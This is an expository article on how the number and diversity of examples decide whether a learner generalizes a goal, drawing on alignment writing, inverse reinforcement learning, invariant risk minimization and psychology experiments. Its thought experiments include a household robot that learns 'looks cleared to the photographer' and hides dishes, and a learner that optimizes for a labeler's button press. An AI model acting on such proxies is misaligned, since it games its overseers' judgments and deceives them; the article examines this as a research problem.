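# When a Goal Is Taught by Examples: How Their Number and Diversity Decide Whether a Learner Generalizes or Copies

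## What it means to specify a goal by examples

Specifying a goal by examples means showing a learner instances of the result a person wants, instead of writing a rule that defines it. The learner may be a child, a robot or a language model. The examples may be photographs of a finished task, recordings of someone doing it, pairs of answers with the better one marked by a person, or conversations that show how an assistant should behave. People use examples because many goals are easy to recognize but very hard to define. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares the task to recognizing cats. Hardly anyone could write a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, yet a program trained on labeled pictures can find one. In the report, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Soares considers whether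 human values could be specified in the same indirect way.

Any set of examples has more in common than the person who chose them had in mind, so the learner has to work out which of the shared properties is the goal. Which one it picks depends partly on how many examples it gets and how much they differ.

### The cleared table

Suppose a family wants its household robot to clear the dinner table. Rather than write a definition of "cleared", the family takes twenty photographs of the cleared table and trains the robot to bring about what they show. Each photograph is a goal exemplar, an example of what the family wants. In every photograph, nothing from the meal is left on the table. This deliberately shared property is the intended invariant.

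The photographs also share other properties by accident. The table is always wooden because the family owns only one table. The light is always morning light because someone took the pictures before work, and the angle never changes because the camera stood on the same shelf. These surface features always occur together with the absence of dishes, so they are confounded with it, and the robot cannot tell from the photographs which of the shared properties the family cares about.

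Engineers can use the photographs to train the robot in more than one way. They often train an agent with a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world or actions, and the agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. The family could write a reward function by hand that subtracts one point for every dish on the table, but then a puddle of soup would not lower the score. A reward model is a reward function that a program learns from examples or comparisons. Here it would take in a camera image and return a number for how cleared the table looks. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, such as the arm's next movement, based on what the camera shows. Engineers can also train a policy directly on demonstrations, without a reward function.

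Either the reward model or the policy can learn a surface feature of the examples. The reward model may give points for morning light, or the policy may learn to rely on the light even though every score it received in training was correct. If the robot is then moved to a different kitchen in the evening, its situation is out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations the training examples came from. If it competently pursues a goal there that fitted the old kitchen but was never the intended one, that is goal misgeneralization, which researchers have deliberately produced in game-playing agents.

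When several rules fit all twenty photographs equally well, whatever makes a learner prefer one of them is called its inductive bias. This bias can come from the structure of a neural network, the training procedure or earlier learning. A dinner guest who saw the photographs would hardly consider their brightness, because guests know what tables are for. An image classifier without that background may learn to detect average brightness much more easily than the absence of forks.

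### What the robot may have learned

"The robot memorized its examples" can describe two different failures. In one, the robot has stored a single photograph and treats resemblance to it as the goal. If that photograph shows a salt cellar near the left edge, the robot puts a salt cellar there and rejects any table without one. In the other, the robot has found a compact rule that fits the whole set, such as "wooden table in morning light", without storing any particular photograph. This rule works on new photographs as long as the family takes them in the same conditions. Both failures are copying, because the robot pursues surface features of its examples, but they call for different tests and remedies.

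A learner can also infer a rule that is too broad. "Any table" fits all twenty photographs too, and a robot following that rule would leave an uncleared table as it is. Photographs of uncleared tables, given as counterexamples, would eliminate the rule. Cosmos' *The variation advantage*, an article on learning research, gives the everyday example of a child learning the word "dog", who also benefits from finding out that foxes are not dogs.

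Three test images are enough to tell these outcomes apart.

| What the robot learned | Cleared wooden table, a new morning | Cleared glass table, evening | Wooden table with dirty plates, morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one stored photograph | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Wooden table in morning light | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Nothing left from the meal | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
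| Any table | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Engineers most often check a learner by holding back some of the original examples and testing on those. This check detects only whether the learner has memorized its training examples. Soares illustrates the problem with an old story about a program trained to detect tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks came from one day and those without from another, and the program did extremely well on the pictures held back from training. It failed on new ones because it had learned to tell a sunny day from a cloudy one. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page from a wiki with many articles on AI alignment, retells the story with the weather reversed. Soares calls the story a parable and Arbital calls it a fable, and it is best read as an illustration of confounded features, not as evidence of how often they mislead real systems.

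### Number and diversity

The family might respond by taking more photographs, but whether that helps depends on how the new ones differ from the old. "Wooden table in morning light" would fit just as well after two hundred more pictures from the same shelf, each taken on a different morning, whereas a single picture taken in the evening would count against it.

Number is how many distinct examples the learner gets, and diversity is how much those examples differ in features other than the intended invariant. Repeating an example does not increase the number. Schiff's *Stimulus variation-based training enhances artificial grammar learning* describes an experiment that separated repetition from number. Some students studied the same 15 strings once, twice or three times, while others studied 15, 30 or 45 different strings. The amount of practice was the same, but only the second arrangement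 gave learners new strings to compare. According to the title, the varied training improved learning.

*How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022), a psychology paper, reviews research on learning in fields from grammar to sport. It finds that variable input generally makes learning harder at first and more robust later. It also shows that researchers use "variability" to mean at least four different things. Set size, or numerosity, is the number of different examples, such as twenty cleared tables or two hundred. Heterogeneity is how much the examples differ from one another, such as whether all twenty tables are oak and of one design or are a mixture of oak, glass, round and folding ones. Situational diversity is how much the surroundings vary, such as whether the same table appears at different times of day or in different kitchens. Scheduling is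 the order and spacing of the examples, such as whether all the oak tables come first and the glass ones a week later, or the two kinds are mixed.

Number means the size of the example set. Diversity includes both heterogeneity and situational diversity, provided the differences don't change what the examples are meant to have in common. Scheduling the examples differently changes neither their number nor their diversity, though it may well change what a learner retains.

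The kind of diversity matters too. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), a study of what infants see in daily life, separates variation among views of one object from variation across objects. The robot could learn from twenty pictures of the family's table, taken from every side, that the camera angle is irrelevant, but it would be as uncertain as ever about the wood. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* reports a visual training experiment in which varying one irrelevant property of the images, phase, helped people carry over what they had learned to a new location, but varying another, contrast, did not. The sample was small and the range of variation narrow, so the particular properties may not matter much. Still, the result is a reason not to treat diversity as a single quantity to increase.

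Number and diversity are hard to separate because they tend to rise together, since a larger collection usually contains more kinds of things. When the review came out, Raviv said in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022) that the four kinds of variability "have never been directly compared". Studies that have since tried to separate number from heterogeneity disagree. Aoki and Zellou (2025), in *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, played English sentences by one Mandarin-accented speaker and altered the pitch and resonance of some, so that listeners believed they were hearing several people. This raised the apparent number of speakers while barely changing the pronunciation. Listeners then understood a new speaker best, but only when both the practice and the test used casual speech. In a categorization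 task, Hosch (2025), in *How categories master variability*, found the reverse pattern. People extended a category more widely after experience with heterogeneous examples, but not because they had seen many different ones.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because understanding a new speaker is always a success, whereas extending a category more widely is a success only if the intended category is wide. A learner who accepts "any table" has generalized widely, but is wrong if the intended category is narrower. Theories of categorization also differ on how additional examples affect learning. Some predict that they broaden what a learner accepts, and others that they narrow it, by what is called the size principle.

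### The problem as alignment researchers posed it

Alignment research, which is about getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, has considered this question from the perspective of the person choosing the examples. Soares imagines a training set of real happy people, rated highly, and real cases of pointless suffering, rated poorly. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a powerful system with that rule might build animatronic dolls that proclaim happiness. A low-rated example of such a doll would have ruled this out, but he finds it entirely plausible that nobody would think to include one. The family with the robot likewise has no photograph of a bare table with the plates swept onto the floor, because nobody thought of it and the floor is outside the frame.

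Diversity is a limited remedy because a person has to think of a feature before they can vary it on purpose, and the features that mislead the learner may be the ones that seemed too obvious to mention. Soares points out that testing has the same weakness, since whoever overlooked a feature in the training set will probably overlook it in the tests.

He suggests that the learner look for features on which its examples carry little information, and ask about them. He calls this ambiguity identification, and warns that a system might ask about irrelevant features such as wind patterns and elevation long before it asks whether people need brains, by which time its operators may have lost interest. Taylor and colleagues (2016) list the problem first among the eight topics in a later MIRI research agenda. Arbital adds that ambiguity identification differs from finding the exact edge of a concept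 by asking about borderline cases. A tank detector that had settled on brightness could show its user meaningless images of medium brightness, be told "not a tank" every time, and conclude only that images of tanks must be brighter. It should instead detect that the user might have meant something other than brightness.

A second Arbital page, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, last edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2016, describes an ambiguity that varied examples do not resolve. The goal is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects there, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Each label is thus the result of a causal chain from the strawberry through her eyes and judgment to the button. The people involved mean the strawberry, but "whatever makes her think it is a strawberry" fits the data as well, and "whatever gets the button pressed" fits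 even better because it also covers her mistakes. If she slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, only a rule about the button accounts for that label.

For the robot, the corresponding rule is "looks cleared to the person holding the camera". If one of the twenty photographs has a dirty glass hidden behind the fruit bowl, this rule fits them better than "cleared" does, and a robot following it would hide the rest of the dishes there too. Adding photographs of other tables in other kitchens would not rule it out, as long as they were all judged in the same way.

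Greater intelligence would help the robot work out what the family meant, up to a point. A learner that knows a lot about households has information the photographs lack, and could use it to rule out the morning light as part of the goal. In a comment on the Arbital page about ambiguous inductions, a reader argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict how a person would classify a new image, so the question is about motivation, not ability. Another reader replies that we can't take this for granted if the system must also learn from examples what a "user" is and what a user wants.

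A more capable learner can also adopt rules that a simpler one cannot represent, such as the rule about the photographer's judgment. The problem may therefore first appear in a system whose simpler predecessors passed every test. Arbital's argument concerns the limiting case of a learner that understands the whole causal chain and optimizes only for predictive accuracy. Real training stops well short of that, and an inductive bias toward simple rules might lead the learner to favor the strawberry over the button as its goal. Arbital suggests looking for learning methods with such a bias. The argument establishes that accuracy on the examples is not enough to ensure this preference.

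A learner can also know what someone meant without pursuing it. Soares compares this to evolution. People understand that natural selection tied sex to reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Similarly, a robot could predict exactly what the family would call "cleared" and still act on a reward model whose scores depend on morning light.

These arguments and thought experiments don't establish how often learners go wrong or how much it would help to improve the examples. Mathematical results concern the limits of what a set of examples can determine, and experiments on human categorization examine what people learn from few or many, similar or varied examples. The most direct evidence comes from neural networks, game-playing agents, robots and language models, where researchers can change the training examples and measure what the system does next.

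## What a set of examples can and cannot settle in theory

In the simplest account of learning from examples, the learner starts with a list of rules that the goal might follow and eliminates the ones each example contradicts. The first photograph of the family's cleared table eliminates the rule "a glass table", because that table is not glass. No number of examples can eliminate a confounded feature, such as the morning light, as long as it appears in all of them.

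### Counting what survives

Other features stay constant across a set of examples only by chance, and this becomes less likely as examples are added. Suppose each photograph has 100 incidental features with two possible values, such as curtains open or closed and chairs pushed in or pulled out. If both values are equally likely, the chance that a given feature is the same in all n photographs is (1/2)^(n−1). For eight photographs that is 1 in 128, so on average about 0.8 of the 100 features are constant by accident. If each feature instead departs from its usual value in only 5% of photographs, the chance that all eight show the usual value is 0.95^8, or about 0.66, so on average about 66 features are constant.

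| Photographs | Constant features if each varies evenly | If each departs from its usual value 5% of the time | If none ever varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 81 | 100 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 66 | 100 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 36 | 100 |
| 95 | practically 0 | 0.8 | 100 |

The family would need about 95 photographs of its usual, slightly varying kitchen to settle as much as eight evenly varied photographs would. If the family can arrange the scenes, two photographs are enough, as long as every incidental feature differs between them.

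This count covers only simple rules, which require certain features to have certain values. A rule such as "a wooden table in the morning or a glass table in the evening" could fit both of the arranged photographs. A learner that treated every possible set of images as a candidate goal would learn nothing about new images by elimination. For each set that fits the examples and includes a given new image, another differs only in leaving that image out, so exactly half of the sets that fit include it. The learner therefore needs an inductive bias to generalize at all, and the number of examples it needs depends on how many kinds of rule that bias lets it consider.

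### Why more of the same narrows a rule

Elimination treats all surviving rules alike, even though the examples would be a much bigger coincidence under some of them than under others. A Bayesian learner accounts for this by multiplying each rule's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing these examples if the rule were the right one.

Suppose someone draws n examples independently and at random from the |h| things that satisfy rule h. Each particular example has probability 1/|h|, so a particular series of n has probability 1/|h|^n. If two rules both fit the examples, the one that covers fewer things therefore has the higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Psychologists call this the size principle.

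Say there are 100 kinds of cleared table, and 10 of them are wooden tables in morning light. One example from those 10 has a likelihood of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one, so it favors the narrow rule by 10 to 1. Three such examples favor it by 1,000 to 1. A learner that began by thinking the broad rule a thousand times more probable would now consider the two rules equally probable. A single photograph of a cleared glass table would rule out the narrow rule, under which its likelihood is zero.

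The same reasoning applies to features that vary by degree. Suppose the examples span 10 units of brightness, and the learner compares a rule that accepts exactly that range with one that accepts 10 units more. After ten examples, the likelihood of the wider rule is (10/20)^10 of the narrower one's, or about a thousandth. If the ten examples had spanned 40 units, the likelihood of a rule 10 units wider would be (40/50)^10 of the narrower one's, or about a ninth. More examples within a fixed range make the learner stricter, and a wider range makes it more lenient. This happens separately for each feature, so photographs in all kinds of light but always of wooden tables would make the robot lenient about light and strict about wood. Word-learning experiments have tested whether people behave this way.

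The size principle holds only under strong sampling, in which the examples are drawn from the goal class. Under weak sampling, someone picks scenes without regard to the goal and then labels them. For instance, the robot might take a picture every hour and ask the family whether the table is cleared. Every rule that fits the labels then has the same likelihood, because the size of the class did not affect which scenes were picked. A thousand more wooden tables would not change the prior odds between the narrow and the broad rule.

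The family's photographs fit neither description. They all show cleared tables, but only tables that happened to stand in front of the shelf. The family would have taken the same twenty pictures whether or not it cared about wood, so the pictures are no evidence that it does. A robot that assumed they were drawn at random from everything the family wants would still favor the narrow rule by 10^20 to 1. When a learner is wrong about how its examples were produced, more examples make it more confident without making it more accurate.

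### What negative examples add

Positive examples cannot eliminate a rule that is too broad, such as "any table". The size principle makes such a rule less probable, but only under strong sampling. A photograph of a dirty table, labeled as wrong, eliminates the rule no matter how the family chose it.

Negative examples have the opposite limitation, in that they cannot show that a rule is too narrow. The rule "nothing left from the meal, and the table is wooden" correctly rejects every dirty table. Only a positive example of a cleared table made of another material contradicts it.

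A negative example removes more rules the closer it comes to being a correct example. A picture of a forest at night removes almost none, because few plausible rules would have accepted it. The most useful negative is the family's own table, photographed from the same shelf in the same morning light, with one dirty plate on it. It keeps all 100 incidental features at their usual values and lacks only the intended invariant, so it removes every rule made up only of incidental features. If the learner considers only rules that list required values, three photographs then settle the goal completely, while twenty from the shelf leave it far from settled. Two cleared tables that differ in every incidental feature remove every rule that requires an incidental feature, and the dirty table removes "accept everything".

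The calculation assumes that the family has a complete list of the features, which Soares's example of the dolls gives reason to doubt.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

A demonstration shows what someone does but not why, so it is less direct evidence of a goal than a photograph is of its subject. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behavior. The reward function is identifiable if unlimited observation would leave only one candidate, but observing an agent in a single environment, however long, generally leaves more than one.

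Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent in a small maze that always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Both explanations predict the same behavior in this maze, but moving the walls distinguishes between them. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives an idea of their relative worth.

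Some ambiguity remains in every maze, because adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it harmless, like not knowing whether someone counts in dollars or cents. They call the uncertainty about y experimental unidentifiability, which more environments can remove.

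An experimenter who can design environments freely provably needs very few of them to learn what each state is worth to an agent. The experimenter first offers the agent a choice between staying in one state forever and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the experimenter learns what the state is worth. The number of environments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For a hundred states and an error of one hundredth of the range between the worst and best values, the procedure takes roughly twenty environments.

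The proof requires an agent that acts optimally and an experimenter who can see its whole policy and change how its environment works at will. Amin and Singh call that last ability unrealistic. For an experimenter limited to a fixed set of environments, they show that always picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions is nearly as good as the best possible plan. In both cases, the environments are informative because the experimenter chose them so that the remaining reward functions would imply different behavior.

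How much does one environment leave open? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this exactly for entropy-regularized agents, which get a bonus for keeping their choices varied and so take every action at least occasionally. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward function that produces this policy and makes v the long-run value of each state:

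r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that a leads to)

Here λ is the weight of the bonus for variety, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Since v can be anything, the policy leaves one number per state undetermined. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but perfect knowledge of the policy supplies only 300 independent facts about them. The ambiguity arises because behavior depends on both immediate reward and the value of what comes next. Someone who carries plates to the sink may want an empty table, or may only want to get the washing-up done.

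Cao and colleagues prove that observing a second agent with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant, if the second agent has a different discount factor or acts in an environment where actions have different consequences. The two settings must meet a condition called value-distinguishing. Roughly, no shift of value between present and future, other than by a constant, can have the same effect in both. Cao and colleagues also warn that if two environments barely satisfy the condition, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward.

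*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into one that a computer can check. The two policies give a system of linear equations with two unknown values for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the system's rank, the number of independent equations, is one less than the number of unknowns. In a grid of 100 squares, two experts met this condition although their worlds differed only in how often a move went astray, 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other.

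Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, such as the weather. If the family is happier on sunny mornings, no demonstration can show it, because nothing the demonstrator does affects the sun. This gap does no harm if the robot can't affect the sun either, but it matters if the robot can control something the demonstrator could not. For example, if the family likes sunny mornings because the room is bright, a robot that can work the blinds needs to know that.

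A learner may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues show that any reward compatible with two experts gives optimal behavior in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not rule out any more candidate rewards. In their test on a windy grid, further experts added nothing after the first four, each of whom acted under a different wind pattern. The recovered reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under wind patterns it had not encountered. In a model of company investment, telling the learner which three features the reward depended on made an otherwise unidentifiable reward exactly identifiable.

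All of this assumes that the demonstrators optimize a reward in a known way. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to some other kinds of near-optimal agent but acknowledge that people don't follow the idealized model.

### Looking for what stays the same

A reward model that learns from images also has to find useful features in the pixels, because nobody gives it a list of states or features. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose a way to do this with varied data. Their example is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the green or sandy background. In one country 80% of the cow pictures might show pasture, and in another 90%. Engineers usually mix all the data together, which discards the evidence that the link between cows and grass varies from place to place while the shape of a cow does not.

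Invariant risk minimization separates the data into environments, which are sets collected under different conditions. It searches for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every environment. A small example shows why ordinary training fails to find such a representation. Suppose Y equals its cause X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The environments differ in σ², the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in every environment. The best prediction from both variables gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. A learner that only minimizes its error will therefore rely almost entirely on X₂, and will fail badly wherever something else disturbs X₂.

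Arjovsky and colleagues tried a practical version on handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so a model that read every digit correctly would score 75%. They also colored each digit red or green. The color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test. A model trained the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test. A model trained with the invariant method scored 70.8% and 66.9%. Two environments were enough here, but the researchers had built them to differ in how often color matched the label, and they told the algorithm which environment each picture came from.

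The theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires much more. It covers data that are a linear mixture of stable and unstable variables. It guarantees that what is invariant in training is invariant everywhere if there are at least d − r + d/r environments, where d is the dimension of the data and r that of the representation. The environments must also be diverse, meaning that each adds a new constraint, so random halves of one large dataset don't count as two environments. Arjovsky and colleagues were unable to prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear representations.

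### How many environments it takes

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found exactly how many environments invariant risk minimization needs in a simple model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, some stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d_e unstable features, whose average for a given label depends on the environment. The features have Gaussian noise, and the learner sees a linear mixture of them, with unlimited data from each of E environments. If E is greater than d_e, the method finds the predictor that uses only the stable features, apart from degenerate cases. If E is d_e or less and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features passes the method's test for invariance and has a lower error than the correct predictor, so the method will select it instead.

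An example with two kitchens and two surface features, wood and brightness, shows why. Suppose cleared tables average 3 on wood and 1 on brightness in the first kitchen, and 1 and 3 in the second, while uncleared tables have the same averages with a minus sign. Each feature alone is more informative in one kitchen than in the other, so neither looks stable. But their sum averages 4 in both kitchens, so it seems as dependable as the absence of dishes. If cleared tables in a third kitchen average 1 on each feature, the sum there is only 2, and no other weighted sum of the two features has the same nonzero average in all three kitchens. If they average 2 on each feature instead, the third kitchen doesn't help, because the sum is again 4. Adding environments helps here only if each new one differs from the others in a new direction.

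With 100 incidental features in the family's photographs, the threshold is 101 kitchens, whereas three well-chosen photographs were enough earlier. The number is higher mainly because this learner can add up features in any proportion, so it can find combinations that happen to balance. The earlier learner could only consider lists of required values, which left it few ways to go wrong. Experiments have compared networks trained on few tasks with networks trained on many.

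With nonlinear representations the problem is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the correct one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and nearly satisfies the practical version of the invariance test. Yet it relies on unstable features in any environment that differs enough from those in training, and if those features then point the opposite way, it is wrong almost every time. Only training environments that roughly cover the whole range of possibilities prevent this, and with those, ordinary training would do about as well. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and that the method penalizes it only slightly. Whether training would produce it depends on the learner's inductive bias.

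The linear threshold applies to one family of methods, and others can need fewer environments because they use more of the data's structure. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) describes an algorithm that uses how spurious features shift within each class. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, it needs 11 environments instead of 101. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) describes a method intended to need a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions. It assumes that the spurious features vary together in a different, random pattern in each environment. This stronger assumption about diversity may not hold for kitchens in one town.

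Invariance can also be the wrong thing to look for. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which the method selects an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments than another would. It also points out that an invariant predictor may not look invariant in a finite sample.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 clarify what kind of diversity a learner needs. In simulations with two features, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) shows that two environments leave two sets of features that both look invariant, and that adding a third environment leaves only one. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes which feature sets can remain invariant when the environments never change how the target itself arises. Under two conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all of the target's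 direct causes and none of its effects, so the direct causes are only the smallest such set. The conditions are that the environments disturb the link between the target and its effects, which rules out sets containing an effect, and that they vary the causes, which rules out sets missing a cause. Environments can meet either condition without meeting the other, so a collection described as "diverse" may still lack the diversity the learner needs. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) arrives at similar conditions and adds that spurious features must not exactly compensate for a missing cause.

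Even with suitable environments, checking for invariance is error-prone. Patel tried two natural statistical tests that should have rejected truly invariant sets 5% of the time. One rejected them 49% of the time, and the other rejected them every time.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, relate the number of examples a learner needs to their diversity. They measure diversity by γ, the largest typical difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. Otherwise, in a linear model with Gaussian noise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to 1/(|E|γ²), where |E| is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, so the total stays the same, while doubling γ cuts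 the total to a quarter.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the number of environments. However, their formula also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, and the differences among |E| environments span at most |E| − 1 directions. The full advantage of diversity therefore still requires more environments than spurious dimensions, as in the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

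Their other main result concerns computing time. They construct problems in which a moderate number of examples from just two environments determines the stable feature. An exhaustive search would find it, but no fast algorithm can, assuming that a certain kind of search for a few relevant variables among many is as hard as it seems. These problems are worst cases, and the proof doesn't show how common they are in practice. But they mean that a learner can fail even when its examples contain all the information it needs.

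## How the number and spread of examples change what people learn

For more than fifty years, psychologists have taught people invented categories from examples and then tested them on new members. In *The Role of Variability in Learning Generalization*, a dissertation that reviews much of this research, Gorman says that psychologists usually vary either the number of different examples or how much those examples differ. Varied examples often help people recognize new members, but one of the best-known results reversed when researchers equalized the amount of practice.

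### Tight and loose dot patterns

Posner and Keele (1968), in *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, taught people to sort patterns of dots into categories. Each category had a prototype, such as dots arranged in a triangle or the letter M. Learners saw only distortions of the prototype, in which the dots had moved by random amounts. Some people learned from tight distortions, which stayed close to the prototype, and others from loose ones.

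Afterwards, people classified the prototype, which they had never seen, more easily than other new patterns from its category. Those who had learned from loose patterns were also better at classifying new, highly distorted ones. The paper's abstract concludes that people extract information about the prototype from stored examples "with very high efficiency". In a 1970 follow-up, Posner and Keele tested people again after a week. People's accuracy had fallen on the patterns they had studied, but hardly at all on the prototype.

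Posner and Keele kept everyone in training until they reached a set level of accuracy. Loose patterns are harder to learn, so the people who studied them tended to get more practice. Hu and Nosofsky (2024), in *High-Variability Training Does Not Enhance Generalization in the Prototype-Distortion Paradigm*, gave everyone the same amount of practice. Their 304 students sorted 270 different patterns into three categories and got feedback after each answer. The patterns had low, medium, high or mixed distortion, depending on the group. Gorman (2024), in *Combined Experiments*, gives each group's accuracy in the final test, where guessing would score about 33%.

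| Distortion in training | Patterns from training | Unseen prototype | New, low distortion | New, medium distortion | New, high distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86% | 93% | 87% | 77% | 64% |
| Medium | 70% | 79% | 75% | 69% | 63% |
| Mixed | 70% | 81% | 76% | 70% | 59% |
| High | 53% | 64% | 64% | 59% | 51% |

Every group classified the unseen prototype better than the patterns it had trained on, so that part of the original finding holds up well. But the advantage of loose training did not hold up, because students who trained on tight patterns beat those who trained on loose ones even on new, highly distorted patterns, the kind the loose group had practiced.

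The loose group's accuracy fell less as the test patterns moved away from the prototype, by 13 points compared with 29 for the tight group. A researcher who looked only at the slope could mistake this for better generalization, but the loose group had learned less to begin with. The same caution applies to an older result in Gorman's review. Catalano and Kleiner (1984) had people press a button in time with the last of a row of lights. Those who had practiced at four speeds lost less accuracy at unfamiliar speeds than those who had practiced at one, and Catalano and Kleiner interpreted the gentler slope as a benefit of variety.

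More practice may be only part of the reason Posner and Keele found the opposite. Gorman notes that they used recognizable shapes as prototypes, while Hu and Nosofsky used random ones. Someone who notices that a pattern looks like a bent M can compare the next pattern with that shape. Still, tight training also led to better results in an unpublished pilot in Gorman's compilation, in which 146 students saw 27 patterns ten times each. They classified 53% to 83% of new distortions correctly after tight training, depending on how distorted these were, and 40% to 45% after loose training.

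Experiments with cartoon animals gave much the same result as those with dots. Bowman and Zeithamova (2020), in *Training Set Coherence and Set Size Effects on Concept Generalization and Recognition*, varied the number of examples per category and their coherence (how closely they resembled the category's average member). Coherent examples led to faster learning and better generalization, while the number of examples made little difference. In two later experiments, Bowman and Zeithamova found that training on coherent examples helped even with the test items furthest from the average. In one of those experiments, nearly half of those trained on the least coherent examples scored no better than chance.

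These results are weaker evidence about diversity than they seem, because moving the dots changes the arrangement that the category's members are supposed to share. A loose pattern is therefore a poorer example of its category. For the family with the robot, this would be like labeling photographs of tables "cleared" when a few cups were left on them. Photographs of perfectly cleared tables in different light would not have this flaw.

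### Adding more examples

Homa and colleagues also used dot patterns, but varied how many defined a category. In *Prototype abstraction and the rejection of extraneous patterns* (Homa and Hibbs, 1978), people learned one category from three patterns and another from six. After a delay, people did worse on both, but they still classified new patterns more accurately if the patterns belonged to the category learned from six.

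The value of spread may depend on the number of examples. Homa and Vosburgh compared training on tight dot patterns with training on a mixture of tight and loose ones in *Category breadth and the abstraction of prototypical information*. The tight patterns gave better transfer when a category had only three training members, while the mixture gave better transfer when it had more. With three loose patterns, it is hard to tell which displacements are accidental. Additional patterns move the same dots in other directions, so the accidental displacements begin to cancel out. But a large number of examples is not always enough to make spread useful. Hu and Nosofsky's students saw 90 patterns per category, and the mixture still gave them no advantage over tight patterns.

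People also don't keep benefiting as the number of examples rises. In an earlier experiment, *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat* (2022), Hu and Nosofsky gave 89 students 225 trials each. One group saw the same 15 patterns, five per category, in each of 15 blocks. The other group saw new patterns in every block. On the final test, the two groups were within two percentage points of each other on every kind of new pattern. Their accuracy on highly distorted ones was 73% with repetition and 72% without. Repetition did improve accuracy on the trained patterns, from 84% to 91%. Five examples per category may already have canceled out most of the accidental features of individual examples, leaving the distortion of the test patterns as the main source of difficulty.

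Seeing more examples has helped more consistently with natural categories, which are more complicated. Gorman describes an experiment by Nosofsky and colleagues (2019) in which people learned ten categories of rock from either three or nine examples of each, with the same total number of trials. Those who saw nine were clearly better at classifying new rocks. Wahlheim and colleagues (2012) found the same with birds in four experiments. People classified unfamiliar birds better after seeing many examples a few times each, and familiar ones better after seeing a few examples many times. Random dot patterns vary only in the positions of their dots, but granite varies in color, grain and texture, so three pieces can easily share a property that other granite lacks.

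Animal studies show more clearly when learners stop copying. Magnotti, Katz, Wright and Kelly (2015) trained Clark's nutcrackers, birds of the crow family, to report whether two pictures were the same or different. Eight pictures make only 64 ordered pairs, so a bird could in principle memorize every answer. After training on eight pictures, the nutcrackers only partly applied the rule to new ones. Each doubling of the training set improved transfer by about the same amount, and somewhere between 64 and 128 pictures, the birds began to do as well with new pictures as with old ones. A set of 128 pictures makes 16,384 pairs. Monkeys needed about as many pictures as the nutcrackers, and pigeons needed about 256, although the pigeons' earlier training with smaller sets may have slowed them down.

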